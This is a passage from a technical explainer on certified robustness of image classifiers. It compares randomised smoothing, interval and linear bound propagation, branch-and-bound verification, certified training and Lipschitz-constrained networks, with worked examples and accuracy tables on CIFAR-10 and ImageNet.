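### What finite sampling costs

The lower bound in step 3 is the *Clopper–Pearson* bound, the true share at which k or more votes out of n would occur with probability exactly α. Suppose 900 of 1,000 noisy copies vote for the candidate. If the true share were 0.867, a count of 900 or more would occur about once in 1,000 trials, so with α = 0.001 the bound is p_A = 0.867. At σ = 0.5, the radius is then 0.56, compared with 0.64 if the true share were known to be 0.9. With 90,000 votes out of 100,000, the radius rises to 0.63.

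More votes help much less at large radii. Even if all n votes agree, the bound is only α^(1/n), because a class with exactly that share would win every vote with probability α. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001,

p_A = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993, and R = σ · Φ⁻¹(0.99993) ≈ 3.8σ.

No image can receive a larger certificate from 100,000 votes, even if the base classifier answers A everywhere. The number of unanimous votes needed rises steeply with the radius:

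| Radius to certify | Unanimous votes needed at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1σ | 40 |
| 2σ | about 300 |
| 3σ | about 5,100 |
| 4σ | about 218,000 |
| 5σ | about 24 million |

Because of the cap, graphs of certified accuracy against radius drop abruptly to zero. At σ = 0.5 the cap is 1.9, and the certified accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier falls from 29 per cent at radius 1.5 to zero at radius 2.

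Part of this loss is avoidable. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that the Clopper–Pearson bound is more cautious than necessary. If the true share is above α^(1/n), the bound can never exceed it, so the failure rate is zero instead of α. He corrects this by including a random number between 0 and 1 in the calculation. If that number is 0.5, 100,000 unanimous votes certify 3.84σ, up from 3.81σ. The gain is small, but the new bound fails with probability exactly α at every share, and Voráček proves that no valid bound is tighter.

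He also questions the fixed number of votes. Ten votes may be enough to show that an image cannot be certified at the required radius, while another image may still be undecided after 100,000. Repeating the same test as more votes are drawn would push the overall failure rate above the permitted level, α, because each test is another chance to fail. One of his solutions tests only after 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on votes, with failure rates of α/2, α/6, α/12, α/20 and so on. These rates never add up to more than α, however long the sampling lasts, so the procedure can stop as soon as a test gives a clear result.

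### Training on noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but a network trained only on clean images will rarely produce a useful vote. When the dimension d is high, Gaussian noise almost always has a length close to σ√d. On a 224×224 colour image with σ = 0.5, that length is about 194, or about 300 times the radius of 0.64 in the example. The noisy copies look nothing like the clean training images, and the network hasn't been trained to classify them. When Lecuyer and colleagues left the noise out of training, certified accuracy fell to nearly zero.

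The usual remedy is to add fresh Gaussian noise to each training image and keep the correct label. Cohen and colleagues show that minimising the standard cross-entropy loss on such images approximately maximises the probability of a correct vote. Certified accuracy was highest when training and testing used the same σ, and too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

Li, Wang and colleagues instead trained the network on the clean image and added a second loss term that penalises disagreement between its predictions on the clean and noisy images. The loss resembles that of TRADES, but the nearby image comes from random noise rather than an attack, so training needs no inner search. Later work also combined smoothing with adversarial training to obtain better base classifiers.

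### The certificate covers g, not f

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the base classifier f. There may be an adversarial example for f very close to x, in a region so small that random noise almost never falls into it. That region would barely affect the vote, so g could have a large certified radius even though a tiny perturbation makes f fail. A system that certifies g in testing but runs f alone in use, to save time, therefore has no certificate. The system must classify by the vote, at the same σ, and count every vote, because discarding some would invalidate the bound on p_A.

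The proof requires only that the attacker's change has an ℓ2 length below R and does not depend on the noise still to be drawn.

### Why large images are a problem for ℓ∞ guarantees

The formula for R does not contain the number of colour values d, and higher resolution can help against ℓ2 changes. Cohen and colleagues consider a classifier that first averages each 2×2 block of pixels. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the larger image can take twice the noise and yield the same vote, which doubles the certified ℓ2 radius.

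For ℓ∞ changes, the guaranteed radius is R/√d, and √d doubles too, so averaging leaves this radius unchanged if σ grows with the resolution. At a fixed σ, the radius shrinks as the resolution increases. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 unanimous votes, it is 8.8/255 on a 32×32 colour image, 1.25/255 at 224×224 and 0.27/255 at 1024×1024, the size of the runway images discussed earlier. To guarantee 8/255 at 224×224, R would have to be 12.2, which even with a unanimous vote would require σ = 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

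A different kind of noise might seem to offer a way out, but three papers from 2020 show how little room there is.

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, study certification methods that use only how often each label occurs under noise. They show that when the input dimension d is large, no such method can achieve non-trivial certified accuracy at ℓ∞ radii of order 1/√d or more. The result does not specify the constant factor.

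Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, require the noise to provide a guarantee for every possible base classifier. Let m be the gap between the shares of the winner and the runner-up. Then for 99 per cent of the colour values, the variance of the noise must be at least of order

d · ε² · (1 − m)/m²

to guarantee an ℓ∞ radius of ε. The standard deviation therefore grows in proportion to ε√d, while the colour values stay in a fixed range, so at high enough resolution the noise drowns the image. The requirement relaxes as m approaches 1, but few images receive a nearly unanimous vote under heavy noise.

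The third result, from *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020), also applies to methods that average the predictions of an arbitrary base classifier. The paper concludes that Gaussian noise already gives essentially the best possible dependence on d, even for norms such as ℓ∞. Other distributions may improve the constant, but not the rate at which the radius shrinks as d grows.

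### Using more than the vote

These results do not apply when the certifier has further information about the base classifier. The gradient of the smoothed classifier's vote share is one example, but *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that it improves the radius only slightly in practice and requires many samples. The paper's own method, DSRS, takes a second vote under a different noise distribution. The worst-case base classifier must then match both votes, which excludes many classifiers that match only the first.

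The second distribution can be a version of the first cut off at a certain length, so that it contains only the shorter noise. Suppose f is correct on practically all of this shorter noise. The half-space from the earlier proof may cut through that region and misclassify part of it. It would then lose some of the second vote, and the certifier could rule it out. Under this assumption, and with a modified Gaussian that puts more weight on short noise, DSRS certifies an ℓ2 radius of at least

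0.02 · σ · √d

for sufficiently large d. Dividing by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ, which no longer depends on resolution. At σ = 0.5 this is about 2.5/255. The ℓ2 radius exceeds the 3.8σ cap for 100,000 ordinary votes once a colour image is larger than about 110×110.

How much this helps depends on whether real networks meet the assumption that f makes essentially no errors anywhere within the shorter noise. A finite sample can support this assumption but cannot establish it exactly. Li, Zhang and colleagues report that a well-trained ImageNet network may satisfy it for a significant portion of inputs. Their practical algorithm allows for sampling error and remains valid even if the assumption fails. It gave consistently larger radii than the ordinary vote on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

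Another approach reduces the dimension itself. In *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) split an image into two smaller ones with m and n colour values, where m + n = d, and smooth each separately. They state that the upper limit on the ℓ2 radius falls as 1/√d under ordinary smoothing and as 1/√m + 1/√n under their method. With two equal halves, the second expression is about 2.8/√d, so the limit is higher by a constant factor but still falls at the same rate. This fall cannot apply to every classifier, because the ℓ2 radius of Cohen and colleagues' averaging classifier grows with resolution.

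## How can a network be certified without random sampling?

A network can be certified without random sampling by calculating a bound on its output that holds for every allowed change to the input. Some methods do this by passing the whole set of allowed inputs through the layers. Others build the network so that no layer can magnify a change. These methods certify the network itself, whereas randomised smoothing certifies the vote over noisy copies of an input. Their guarantees also avoid the small failure rate that smoothing has because its votes are only a sample.

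### Passing a box through the layers

The simplest of these calculations is *interval bound propagation* (IBP), which Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, turned into a practical training method. An ℓ∞ ball is a box, because each input coordinate can independently take any value within ε of the original. IBP works out an interval for every unit in the first layer, treats those intervals as the box entering the next layer, and continues to the output. If a box has centre c and half-widths r, a linear layer with weights W and constants b turns it into a box with

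centre Wc + b and half-widths |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so IBP simply applies it to both ends of each interval.

Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and let its output be h₁ + h₂ − 1. This output is the *margin*, the score of the correct class minus that of its only rival, so a positive value means a correct classification. At the input (1, 0) the margin is 1. For an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, IBP proceeds as follows:

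1. The input box has centre (1, 0) and half-widths (0.3, 0.3).
2. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ have centre 1 and half-width 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, so each lies between 0.4 and 1.6.
3. These intervals are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged.
4. The sum h₁ + h₂ lies between 0.8 and 3.2, and the margin between −0.2 and 2.2.

The lower bound is negative, so IBP cannot certify the network at this radius, even though the network is robust there. Both ReLUs are active throughout the box, so the margin equals (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) − 1 = 2x₁ − 1, which is never below 0.4. IBP gives a looser bound because it bounds the hidden units independently. The first unit falls to 0.4 only when x₂ = 0.3 and the second only when x₂ = −0.3, so they cannot both reach 0.4 for the same input.

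Such errors build up with depth. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found in *Certified Training* that most linear and convolutional layers widen the box by a factor of 10 to 100. The advantage of IBP is that it needs only about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

### Linear bounds

*Linear relaxation* gives tighter bounds by keeping track of how each unit depends on the input. A widely used version is CROWN, from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input z lies between l and u, there are three cases:

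- If l ≥ 0, the output is exactly z.
- If u ≤ 0, the output is exactly 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is *unstable*. Its output lies below the line u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of its graph. It also lies above both 0 and z, and CROWN uses z as the lower line if u > −l and 0 otherwise.

CROWN bounds the margin from below by working backwards from the output. It replaces each unit by its lower line where the unit's weight is positive and by its upper line where the weight is negative, until only a linear function of the input remains. The minimum of that function over the ball is its value at the centre minus ε times the size of its coefficients, measured as the sum of their absolute values for an ℓ∞ ball and as their Euclidean length for an ℓ2 ball. CROWN also handles smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid by choosing suitable lines for each.

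In the example, both ReLUs are active, so the x₂ terms cancel and CROWN finds the exact minimum of 0.4. Unstable ReLUs make the bound loose again. With the same hidden units but an input of (0, 0), a radius of 1 and a margin of 2.5 − h₁ − h₂, each ReLU's input ranges from −2 to 2. IBP allows both units to reach 2 at once, which gives a lower bound of −1.5. CROWN uses the upper line (z + 2)/2 for each unit, so h₁ + h₂ is at most x₁ + 2. This is at most 3, which improves the bound to −0.5. The true minimum is 0.5, because no input in the box makes h₁ + h₂ exceed 2.

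### Branch and bound

*Branch and bound* closes this gap by splitting the problem at an unstable ReLU. One case covers the inputs for which the ReLU is active, and the other covers those for which it is inactive. For the second example:

1. If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ is at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5.
2. If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂. CROWN's bound is still −0.5, so the verifier splits this case again, on h₂.
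3. If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 as well, then h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2, and the margin is at least 0.5.
4. If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 instead, then h₂ = 0 and h₁ is at most 2, so the margin is again at least 0.5.

The margin is positive in every final case, which certifies the input. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) describes how such verifiers combine incomplete methods such as CROWN, which supply the lower bounds, with attacks, which search for an input with a negative margin. Finding one would rule out certification. Once every ReLU is fixed, a linear programme gives an exact answer, so the verifier always finishes, though it can take very long.

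IBP and CROWN are therefore sound but incomplete, since a negative bound from either doesn't show whether an adversarial example exists. Branch and bound, Reluplex and solvers based on mixed-integer programming are sound, and also complete given enough time. The mixed-integer solvers represent each ReLU's state as a variable that is either 0 or 1. With a time limit, any of these complete methods may return no answer, as the branch-and-bound verifier MN-BAB did for the PGD-trained network described earlier.

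A complete search can find adversarial examples that PGD misses. Gowal and colleagues ran PGD on their small MNIST network for 200 steps from each of ten random starts around one image of an eight, and found no change of up to 0.1 that caused a misclassification. An exhaustive search found a change within that limit that made the network classify the image as a two.

### Why loose bounds train better

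Certified training includes a verifier's bound in the loss. For each training image, interval bound propagation (IBP) gives a lower bound on the correct class's score and an upper bound on every other score. The training program computes the cross-entropy from these worst-case scores and adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. Gowal and colleagues found they had to start with a perturbation radius of zero and raise it slowly. They also began with the ordinary loss alone and gradually moved to an equal mix of the ordinary and certified losses.

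Training with a tighter bound often gives worse results in practice, even though the bound is closer to the true worst-case loss. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues trained the same MNIST network with several relaxations at a radius of 0.3. IBP gave 86.8 per cent certified accuracy, compared with 70.2 per cent for CROWN. hBox, a modest refinement of intervals that is provably tighter than IBP, reached only 83.7 per cent. The researchers also proved that a strictly tighter relaxation could never do worse with a perfect optimiser, so the problem must lie in how gradient descent optimises the tighter losses.

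Jovanović and colleagues identify two likely causes. One is discontinuity, which affects both CROWN and hBox. Suppose the input to a ReLU ranges from −1 to just under 1, so that CROWN's lower line is 0. If a tiny weight change pushes the upper end just above 1, the lower line becomes z, which is −1 at the lower end of the range. The bound can then drop by 1, which the gradient beforehand does not reflect. The other cause is sensitivity. Under some relaxations, the loss curves sharply as the weights change, so the gradient poorly predicts the effect of a full training step. The IBP loss is continuous and much less sensitive. The team's experiments on several datasets and architectures support this explanation, but attempts to fix one property of a relaxation often made another worse.

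Interval bounds also become tighter during training. The network in the first example could have computed 2·ReLU(x₁) − 1 instead, which has the same value everywhere in the box. Nothing cancels in this form, so IBP finds the exact minimum of 0.4. Minimising the interval bound favours weights of this sort. For an MNIST network that Gowal and colleagues trained with IBP, intervals alone were enough to prove that the error at radius 0.3 was at most 8.21 per cent, and a solver that needs far more computation lowered this bound only to 8.05 per cent. However, restricting the weights in this way makes IBP-trained networks lose much of their clean accuracy.

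### Between adversarial and certified training

More recent methods reduce this loss by bringing attacks back into training. SABR, the method of Müller and colleagues, uses interval bounds only on a small box around an attack point:

1. Run PGD to find an input with a high loss inside the full box of radius ε.
2. Choose a smaller radius τ = λε, where λ is a fraction set in advance.
3. Move the attack point just far enough inwards for a box of radius τ around it to fit inside the full box.
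4. Pass the small box through the network with IBP, and train on the resulting loss.

In the first example, with ε = 0.3, suppose PGD finds the point (0.7, 0) and τ is 0.1. SABR moves the centre to (0.8, 0), and IBP gives a lower bound of 0.2 on the margin. The true minimum is 0.4 and the bound for the full box was −0.2, so the small box, which still contains the worst input, adds much less interval error. The bound in this example is 0.4 − 2τ for any τ up to 0.3.

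PGD may miss the worst input, so the SABR loss is not a sound upper bound on the worst-case loss. Any certificate is still valid, because a sound verifier checks the full box after training.

MTL-IBP, proposed by De Palma and colleagues, keeps the full box and takes a weighted sum of two losses:

(1 − α) · L(attack point) + α · L(IBP bound).

With two classes, the cross-entropy for a margin m is ln(1 + e^(−m)). In the example, it is 0.51 at the attack point, where the margin is 0.4, and 0.80 for the IBP bound of −0.2. With α = 0.1, the combined loss is 0.54.

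Setting α to 0 gives adversarial training and setting it to 1 gives IBP training. The fraction λ does the same for SABR, so adversarial training and IBP training are two ends of a continuum. The choice of setting depends partly on the verifier. A network trained near the adversarial end may be too hard to verify even with branch and bound, while one trained near the IBP end is easy to verify with intervals but less accurate. A more precise verifier allows a smaller α. De Palma and colleagues found that the setting that best approximated the true worst-case loss did not always produce the best network. Kaulen and colleagues tuned SABR and MTL-IBP over the whole trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. They found that SABR was generally stronger when clean accuracy mattered most, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy did.

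Methods on this continuum can also improve robustness to attacks. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) tuned a method closely related to MTL-IBP for accuracy under attack. It prevented catastrophic overfitting in training with single-step attacks, and in a few settings it matched training with five-step PGD. They also measured the IBP loss of networks trained only on attacks and found that it was lower when the training attack used more steps. Stronger adversarial training therefore brings a network somewhat closer to being certifiable, even though the training loss contains no interval bound.

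### Networks that cannot magnify a change

A network's *Lipschitz constant* is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If the constant is 1 in the ℓ2 norm, then for every input x and change δ,

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂,

where f(x) is the list of class scores. This yields a certificate directly from the scores. Let z_A be the highest score and z_B the second highest, and suppose δ changes them by Δ_A and Δ_B. The gap between them shrinks by Δ_B − Δ_A. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √2 · √(Δ_A² + Δ_B²), and so at most √2 · ‖δ‖₂. Class A therefore stays ahead for every change shorter than

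R = (z_A − z_B) / √2.

If a network has Lipschitz constant 1, changing the input by an L2 distance of less than R cannot change the predicted class, where R is the gap between the two highest class scores divided by √2. Scores of 3.0, 1.6 and 0.5 give R = 1.4/1.41, or about 0.99. The same radius covers the remaining classes because their scores are even further below the highest. For a network with Lipschitz constant K, the radius is R/K.

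Ordinary networks rarely have a useful certificate based on the Lipschitz constant. The standard way to bound this constant is to multiply the constants of the layers, which can greatly overestimate it. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so their combined constant is 1, but each layer has constant 2, so the bound is 4. For ten such pairs, the bound is about a million.

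Orthogonal matrices avoid the problem because they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so the product of their spectral norms stays at 1 however many the network uses. The hidden layer in the first example is an orthogonal matrix multiplied by √2, and the output weights have length √2. Multiplying the two factors of √2 gives 2, which is exactly the Lipschitz constant of 2x₁ − 1. At (1, 0) the margin is 1, so the certified ℓ2 radius is 1/2, which is also the true distance to the decision boundary.

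### How LipNeXt keeps the constant at 1

Keeping large matrices orthogonal during training used to be expensive, and most networks of this type had at most 32 million weights. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, found a cheaper way. An ordinary gradient step would destroy orthogonality, so they multiply the weight matrix X by another orthogonal matrix instead:

X ← X · exp(A).

Here A is a small matrix computed from the gradient. It is skew-symmetric, which means that swapping its rows and columns reverses every sign. The exponential of such a matrix is always orthogonal, and in two dimensions it is a rotation.

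An exact matrix exponential takes a lot of computation, but the steps in training a large network are so small that the first few terms of the series I + A + A²/2 + … are almost exact. For a rotation by 0.03 radians, stopping after A²/2 stretches vectors by about one part in ten million. These errors accumulate over many steps, so Hu and colleagues replace every weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each pass through the training data.

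These matrices mix the features at each location in the image, but the network must also combine information from neighbouring locations. Convolutions usually do this, but most do not preserve length exactly. For example, averaging each pixel with its neighbour turns a pattern that alternates between 1 and −1 into zeros. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around the image's edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and change its sign.

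LipNeXt therefore uses shifts. Each block carries out these operations:

1. Add a learned value to each location, so that the network can tell locations apart even though the shifts wrap around the edges.
2. Multiply the features at each location by an orthogonal matrix.
3. Shift one sixteenth of the features by one pixel in each of the four directions, and leave the rest in place.
4. Undo the multiplication of step 2, then multiply by a second orthogonal matrix and add a constant.
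5. Take the absolute value of three quarters of the features, and leave the others as they are.

Steps 1 to 4 preserve the distance between any two inputs. Step 5 cannot increase it, because | |a| − |b| | is never greater than |a − b|. After the last block, the network takes the Euclidean length of each feature over the whole image, which cannot increase distances either. The final layer, which computes the class scores, must meet the same limit for the formula for R to hold. Hu and colleagues presented the network at ICLR in 2026. They scaled it to between one and two billion weights, and certified accuracy on ImageNet was still rising at that size.

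### Comparison with smoothing

| Method | Guarantee | Norm | Suitable networks | Work to certify one input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Deterministic | ℓ∞ | Most designs, after certified training | About two passes |
| Branch and bound with linear bounds | Deterministic | Mainly ℓ∞ | Small ReLU networks, or ones with certified training | From a few bound calculations to a great many |
| Lipschitz constant 1 | Deterministic | ℓ2 | Specially built | One pass |
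| Randomised smoothing | Probabilistic | ℓ2 with Gaussian noise | Any design, after training on noise | Typically 100,000 passes |

Hu and colleagues object that even a failure rate below 0.1 per cent makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. This is a weak objection, because the designer can choose a much lower rate. When all the votes agree, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of votes needed for the same radius. They also object that smoothing needs thousands or tens of thousands of passes through the network for each image, which is harder to answer.

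Smoothing's clearest advantage is that it allows a wider choice of networks, since it can certify a classifier whose internal structure nobody has analysed. LipNeXt, by contrast, had to leave out attention, the central operation of transformers, because attention's Lipschitz constant is hard to control.

Lipschitz certificates share smoothing's weakness against ℓ∞ changes, because converting an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius shrinks it by the same factor whichever method proved it. IBP and CROWN avoid this conversion by bounding the network's outputs directly over an ℓ∞ ball.

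IBP and branch and bound test one radius chosen in advance, so finding the largest certifiable radius takes repeated runs. A Lipschitz network instead computes a certified radius for each prediction in the same pass that classifies the image, so a system in use could check the radius on every camera frame.

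## How much accuracy does a guarantee cost?

On CIFAR-10, a small network reaches 91 per cent clean accuracy with ordinary training. When Mao and colleagues trained the same network to withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, its clean accuracy fell to 79 per cent with adversarial training and to between 48 and 54 per cent with certified training. Certified training let them prove that, for about a third of the test images, the network's prediction was correct and no such change could alter it. The loss of accuracy is smaller for smaller changes, and researchers have reduced it with better tuning, more data and larger networks.

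### CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ changes

The tables below give results for changes of up to 2/255 and 8/255. All rows except the last in each table are for the network used by Mao and colleagues. EDAC is a more recent form of adversarial training than PGD. The last rows come from Hou and Liu, who trained a deeper network with PGD and tested it with 20-step PGD, a weaker attack than the others in the tables.

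Changes of up to 2/255:

| Training | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.27% | – | – |
| PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | none of 10 images |
| EDAC | 89.18% | 72.42% | none of 10 images |
| IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| PGD, deeper network | 93.22% | 81.91% | – |

Changes of up to 8/255:

| Training | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
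|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.27% | – | – |
| PGD | 78.71% | 35.93% | none of 10 images |
| EDAC | 78.95% | 42.48% | none of 10 images |
| IBP | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| TAPS | 49.96% | 35.69% | 35.25% |
| MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |
| PGD, deeper network | 86.40% | 45.09% | – |

TAPS uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest, so that the overestimate from the bounds and the underestimate from the attack partly cancel. Its certified accuracy at 8/255 is 0.44 points below its accuracy under attack, so even a perfect verifier could certify at most 44 more of the 10,000 test images. The low certified accuracy is almost entirely due to the trained network itself, which misclassifies half the images without any attack and another 14 per cent under attack.

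The PGD-trained network has a robust accuracy of at most 35.93 per cent, less than one point above what the verifier proved for TAPS. On this architecture, choosing TAPS over PGD loses 29 points of clean accuracy but almost no robust accuracy. TAPS compares less favourably with EDAC and the deeper network, which may be considerably more robust.

At 2/255, MTL-IBP's clean accuracy is 10 points lower than PGD's, and its certified accuracy is 8 points below the PGD network's accuracy under attack. The verifier also leaves more images undecided, about 3 per cent of the test set.

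Mao and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the larger loss of accuracy at 8/255. They divided the width of the best possible bounds on a network's output by the width of its interval bounds. A ratio near 1 means the interval bounds are almost exact, which requires strong restrictions on the weights. The ratios were near 0 for the best networks at small radii and much higher for networks trained for large radii.

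### What careful tuning changes

Certified training has many settings, such as the learning rate, the weight given to the interval bound and the speed at which the radius grows during training. Most papers chose one compromise between clean and certified accuracy and reported a single network. Kaulen and colleagues compared whole *Pareto fronts* instead. A network is on the Pareto front if improving its clean accuracy would mean accepting a lower certified accuracy, and vice versa. For each training method, they proceeded as follows:

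1. An optimiser proposed values for all the settings together, using earlier results to predict which values would extend the front. It had three runs of 100 trials each.
2. For each trial, they trained a network and estimated its certified accuracy with cheap, incomplete verifiers.
3. They then checked a selection of the best networks with a complete verifier, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image.

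Some of the results for CIFAR-10 are below, with clean accuracy before the slash and certified accuracy after it:

| Radius | Method | Earlier publication | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52% / 53.97% | 76.78% / 59.86% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 81.96% / 64.11% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 80.11% / 63.24% | 79.95% / 63.99% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.94% / 34.97% | 52.59% / 35.09% |
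| 8/255 | SABR | 52.38% / 35.13% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 53.35% / 35.44% | 55.29% / 34.49% |

CROWN-IBP, a 2020 method that trains with a mixture of CROWN and interval bounds, gained more than five points in both clean and certified accuracy at 2/255. One reason is that later researchers had dropped what turned out to be an important step, the gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the certified loss. At 8/255, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in clean accuracy shrank from 4.4 points to 2.7, and the tuned IBP network had the higher certified accuracy.

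Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the field had overstated its recent progress, especially at large radii, where results have improved only marginally since the first IBP methods. The newer methods have a clear advantage at small radii, and SABR in particular performed better than its published results.

Even the tuned figures are probably too high. Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings by accuracy on the test images to stay comparable with earlier work, though they call this common practice clearly problematic. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search using a held-out fifth of the training images to choose the settings, the resulting fronts were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. If the networks trained only on the remaining images, the smaller training set would explain some of the drop.

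### CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 changes

For ℓ2 changes, the main methods are randomised smoothing and networks with Lipschitz constant 1. The smoothing results below come from *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025), whose own method is called rRCM. Hu and colleagues measured the LipNeXt results, in some cases after adding generated images to the training data. The columns after clean accuracy show certified accuracy at the given radius.

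| Classifier | Clean | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, trained on noise | 83.0% | – | 61.0% | – | – | 43.0% | 22.0% |
| Smoothing, SmoothAdv | 82.0% | – | 68.0% | – | – | 54.0% | 32.0% |
| Smoothing, diffusion denoiser | 79.8% | – | 69.9% | – | – | 55.0% | 37.4% |
| Smoothing, rRCM | 83.6% | – | 73.4% | – | – | 61.4% | 39.2% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million weights | 85.0% | 73.2% | – | 58.8% | 43.3% | – | – |
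| The same, with generated images | 88.2% | 79.2% | – | 68.0% | 54.9% | – | – |
| LipNeXt, 512 million weights, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | – | 68.6% | 55.8% | – | – |

The two methods are reported at different radii, but certified accuracy never rises as the radius grows. rRCM certifies 61.4 per cent at radius 0.5, so it certifies at least that much at 0.42, where the best LipNeXt network reaches 55.8 per cent. LipNeXt has higher clean accuracy and may also be ahead at very small radii. Lei and colleagues tested rRCM on only 500 images, which gives a standard error of about two points, so small differences could be due to chance. Neither team lists accuracy under attack beside these figures.

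Smoothing can also compete with certified training at the smaller ℓ∞ radius, 2/255. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.43 covers every ℓ∞ change of that size. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) tested a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25. It had 86.6 per cent clean accuracy and certified 57.0 per cent of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Its clean accuracy was 8 points higher than that of the MTL-IBP network above and its certified accuracy 7 points lower, though it relied on large pretrained networks. Covering the larger ℓ∞ radius, 8/255, takes an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. At 1.75, the same classifier with σ = 1 certified only 7.3 per cent of images, compared with about 35 per cent for certified training.

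### Smoothing on ImageNet since 2019

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67 per cent. The table shows later results, with certified accuracy in every column after the first column of figures.

| Classifier | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noise (2019) | 67.0% | 49.0% | 37.0% | 29.0% | 19.0% |
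| SmoothAdv (2019) | 67.0% | 56.0% | 43.0% | 37.0% | 27.0% |
| Denoised smoothing (2020) | 60.0% | 33.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% | – |
| Diffusion denoiser (2022) | 76.2% | 61.0% | 41.4% | 28.0% | 21.2% |
| rRCM, largest version (2025) | 77.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| Diffusion denoiser, larger classifier, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, larger classifier, σ = 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
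| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |
| LipNeXt, two billion weights | 41.0% | – | 22.4% | – | – |

The first five rows, from Lei and colleagues, follow the custom of reporting accuracy at the best noise level for each radius. This makes the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is, because no single classifier achieves all the figures in any one of these rows. With 100,000 votes, for example, a classifier with σ = 0.25 cannot certify any image beyond a radius of 0.95. Each of the other rows describes a single classifier.

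SmoothAdv (Salman et al., 2019) applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. An attack tailored to one noisy copy of an image might fail on another, so SmoothAdv averages the gradient over several copies and searches for a change that weakens the overall vote. The base classifier then trains on noisy copies of the altered image. Certified accuracy rose by 7 points at radius 0.5 and by 8 points at radius 2.

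Both of these methods train the classifier itself to handle noise. Denoised smoothing places a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier and treats the pair as the base classifier, which the smoothing theorem allows. The denoisers used in 2020 gave poor results, but in 2022 Carlini and others used a *diffusion model*, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 33 to 61 per cent, but at radii of 1.5 and above this method did worse than SmoothAdv.

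Lei and colleagues combined the denoiser and the classifier in one network. They first add the same random noise to an image at two neighbouring strengths, and the network learns to give both copies a similar internal representation, different from those of other images. Repeating this over many strengths links even very noisy copies to the clean image. The network then learns the class labels, with separate training for each noise level.

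rRCM beats SmoothAdv at every radius in the table. Its lead over the diffusion denoiser depends partly on the classifiers used. Lei and colleagues gave the denoiser a classifier the size of their own mid-sized model. When Sun and colleagues used one with 305 million weights, the denoiser matched rRCM at radii 0.5 and 1 but still trailed it at 1.5 and 2.

On ImageNet at radius 1, LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 22.4 per cent, well below the 37 per cent that smoothing reached in 2019.

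### A noise level for each image

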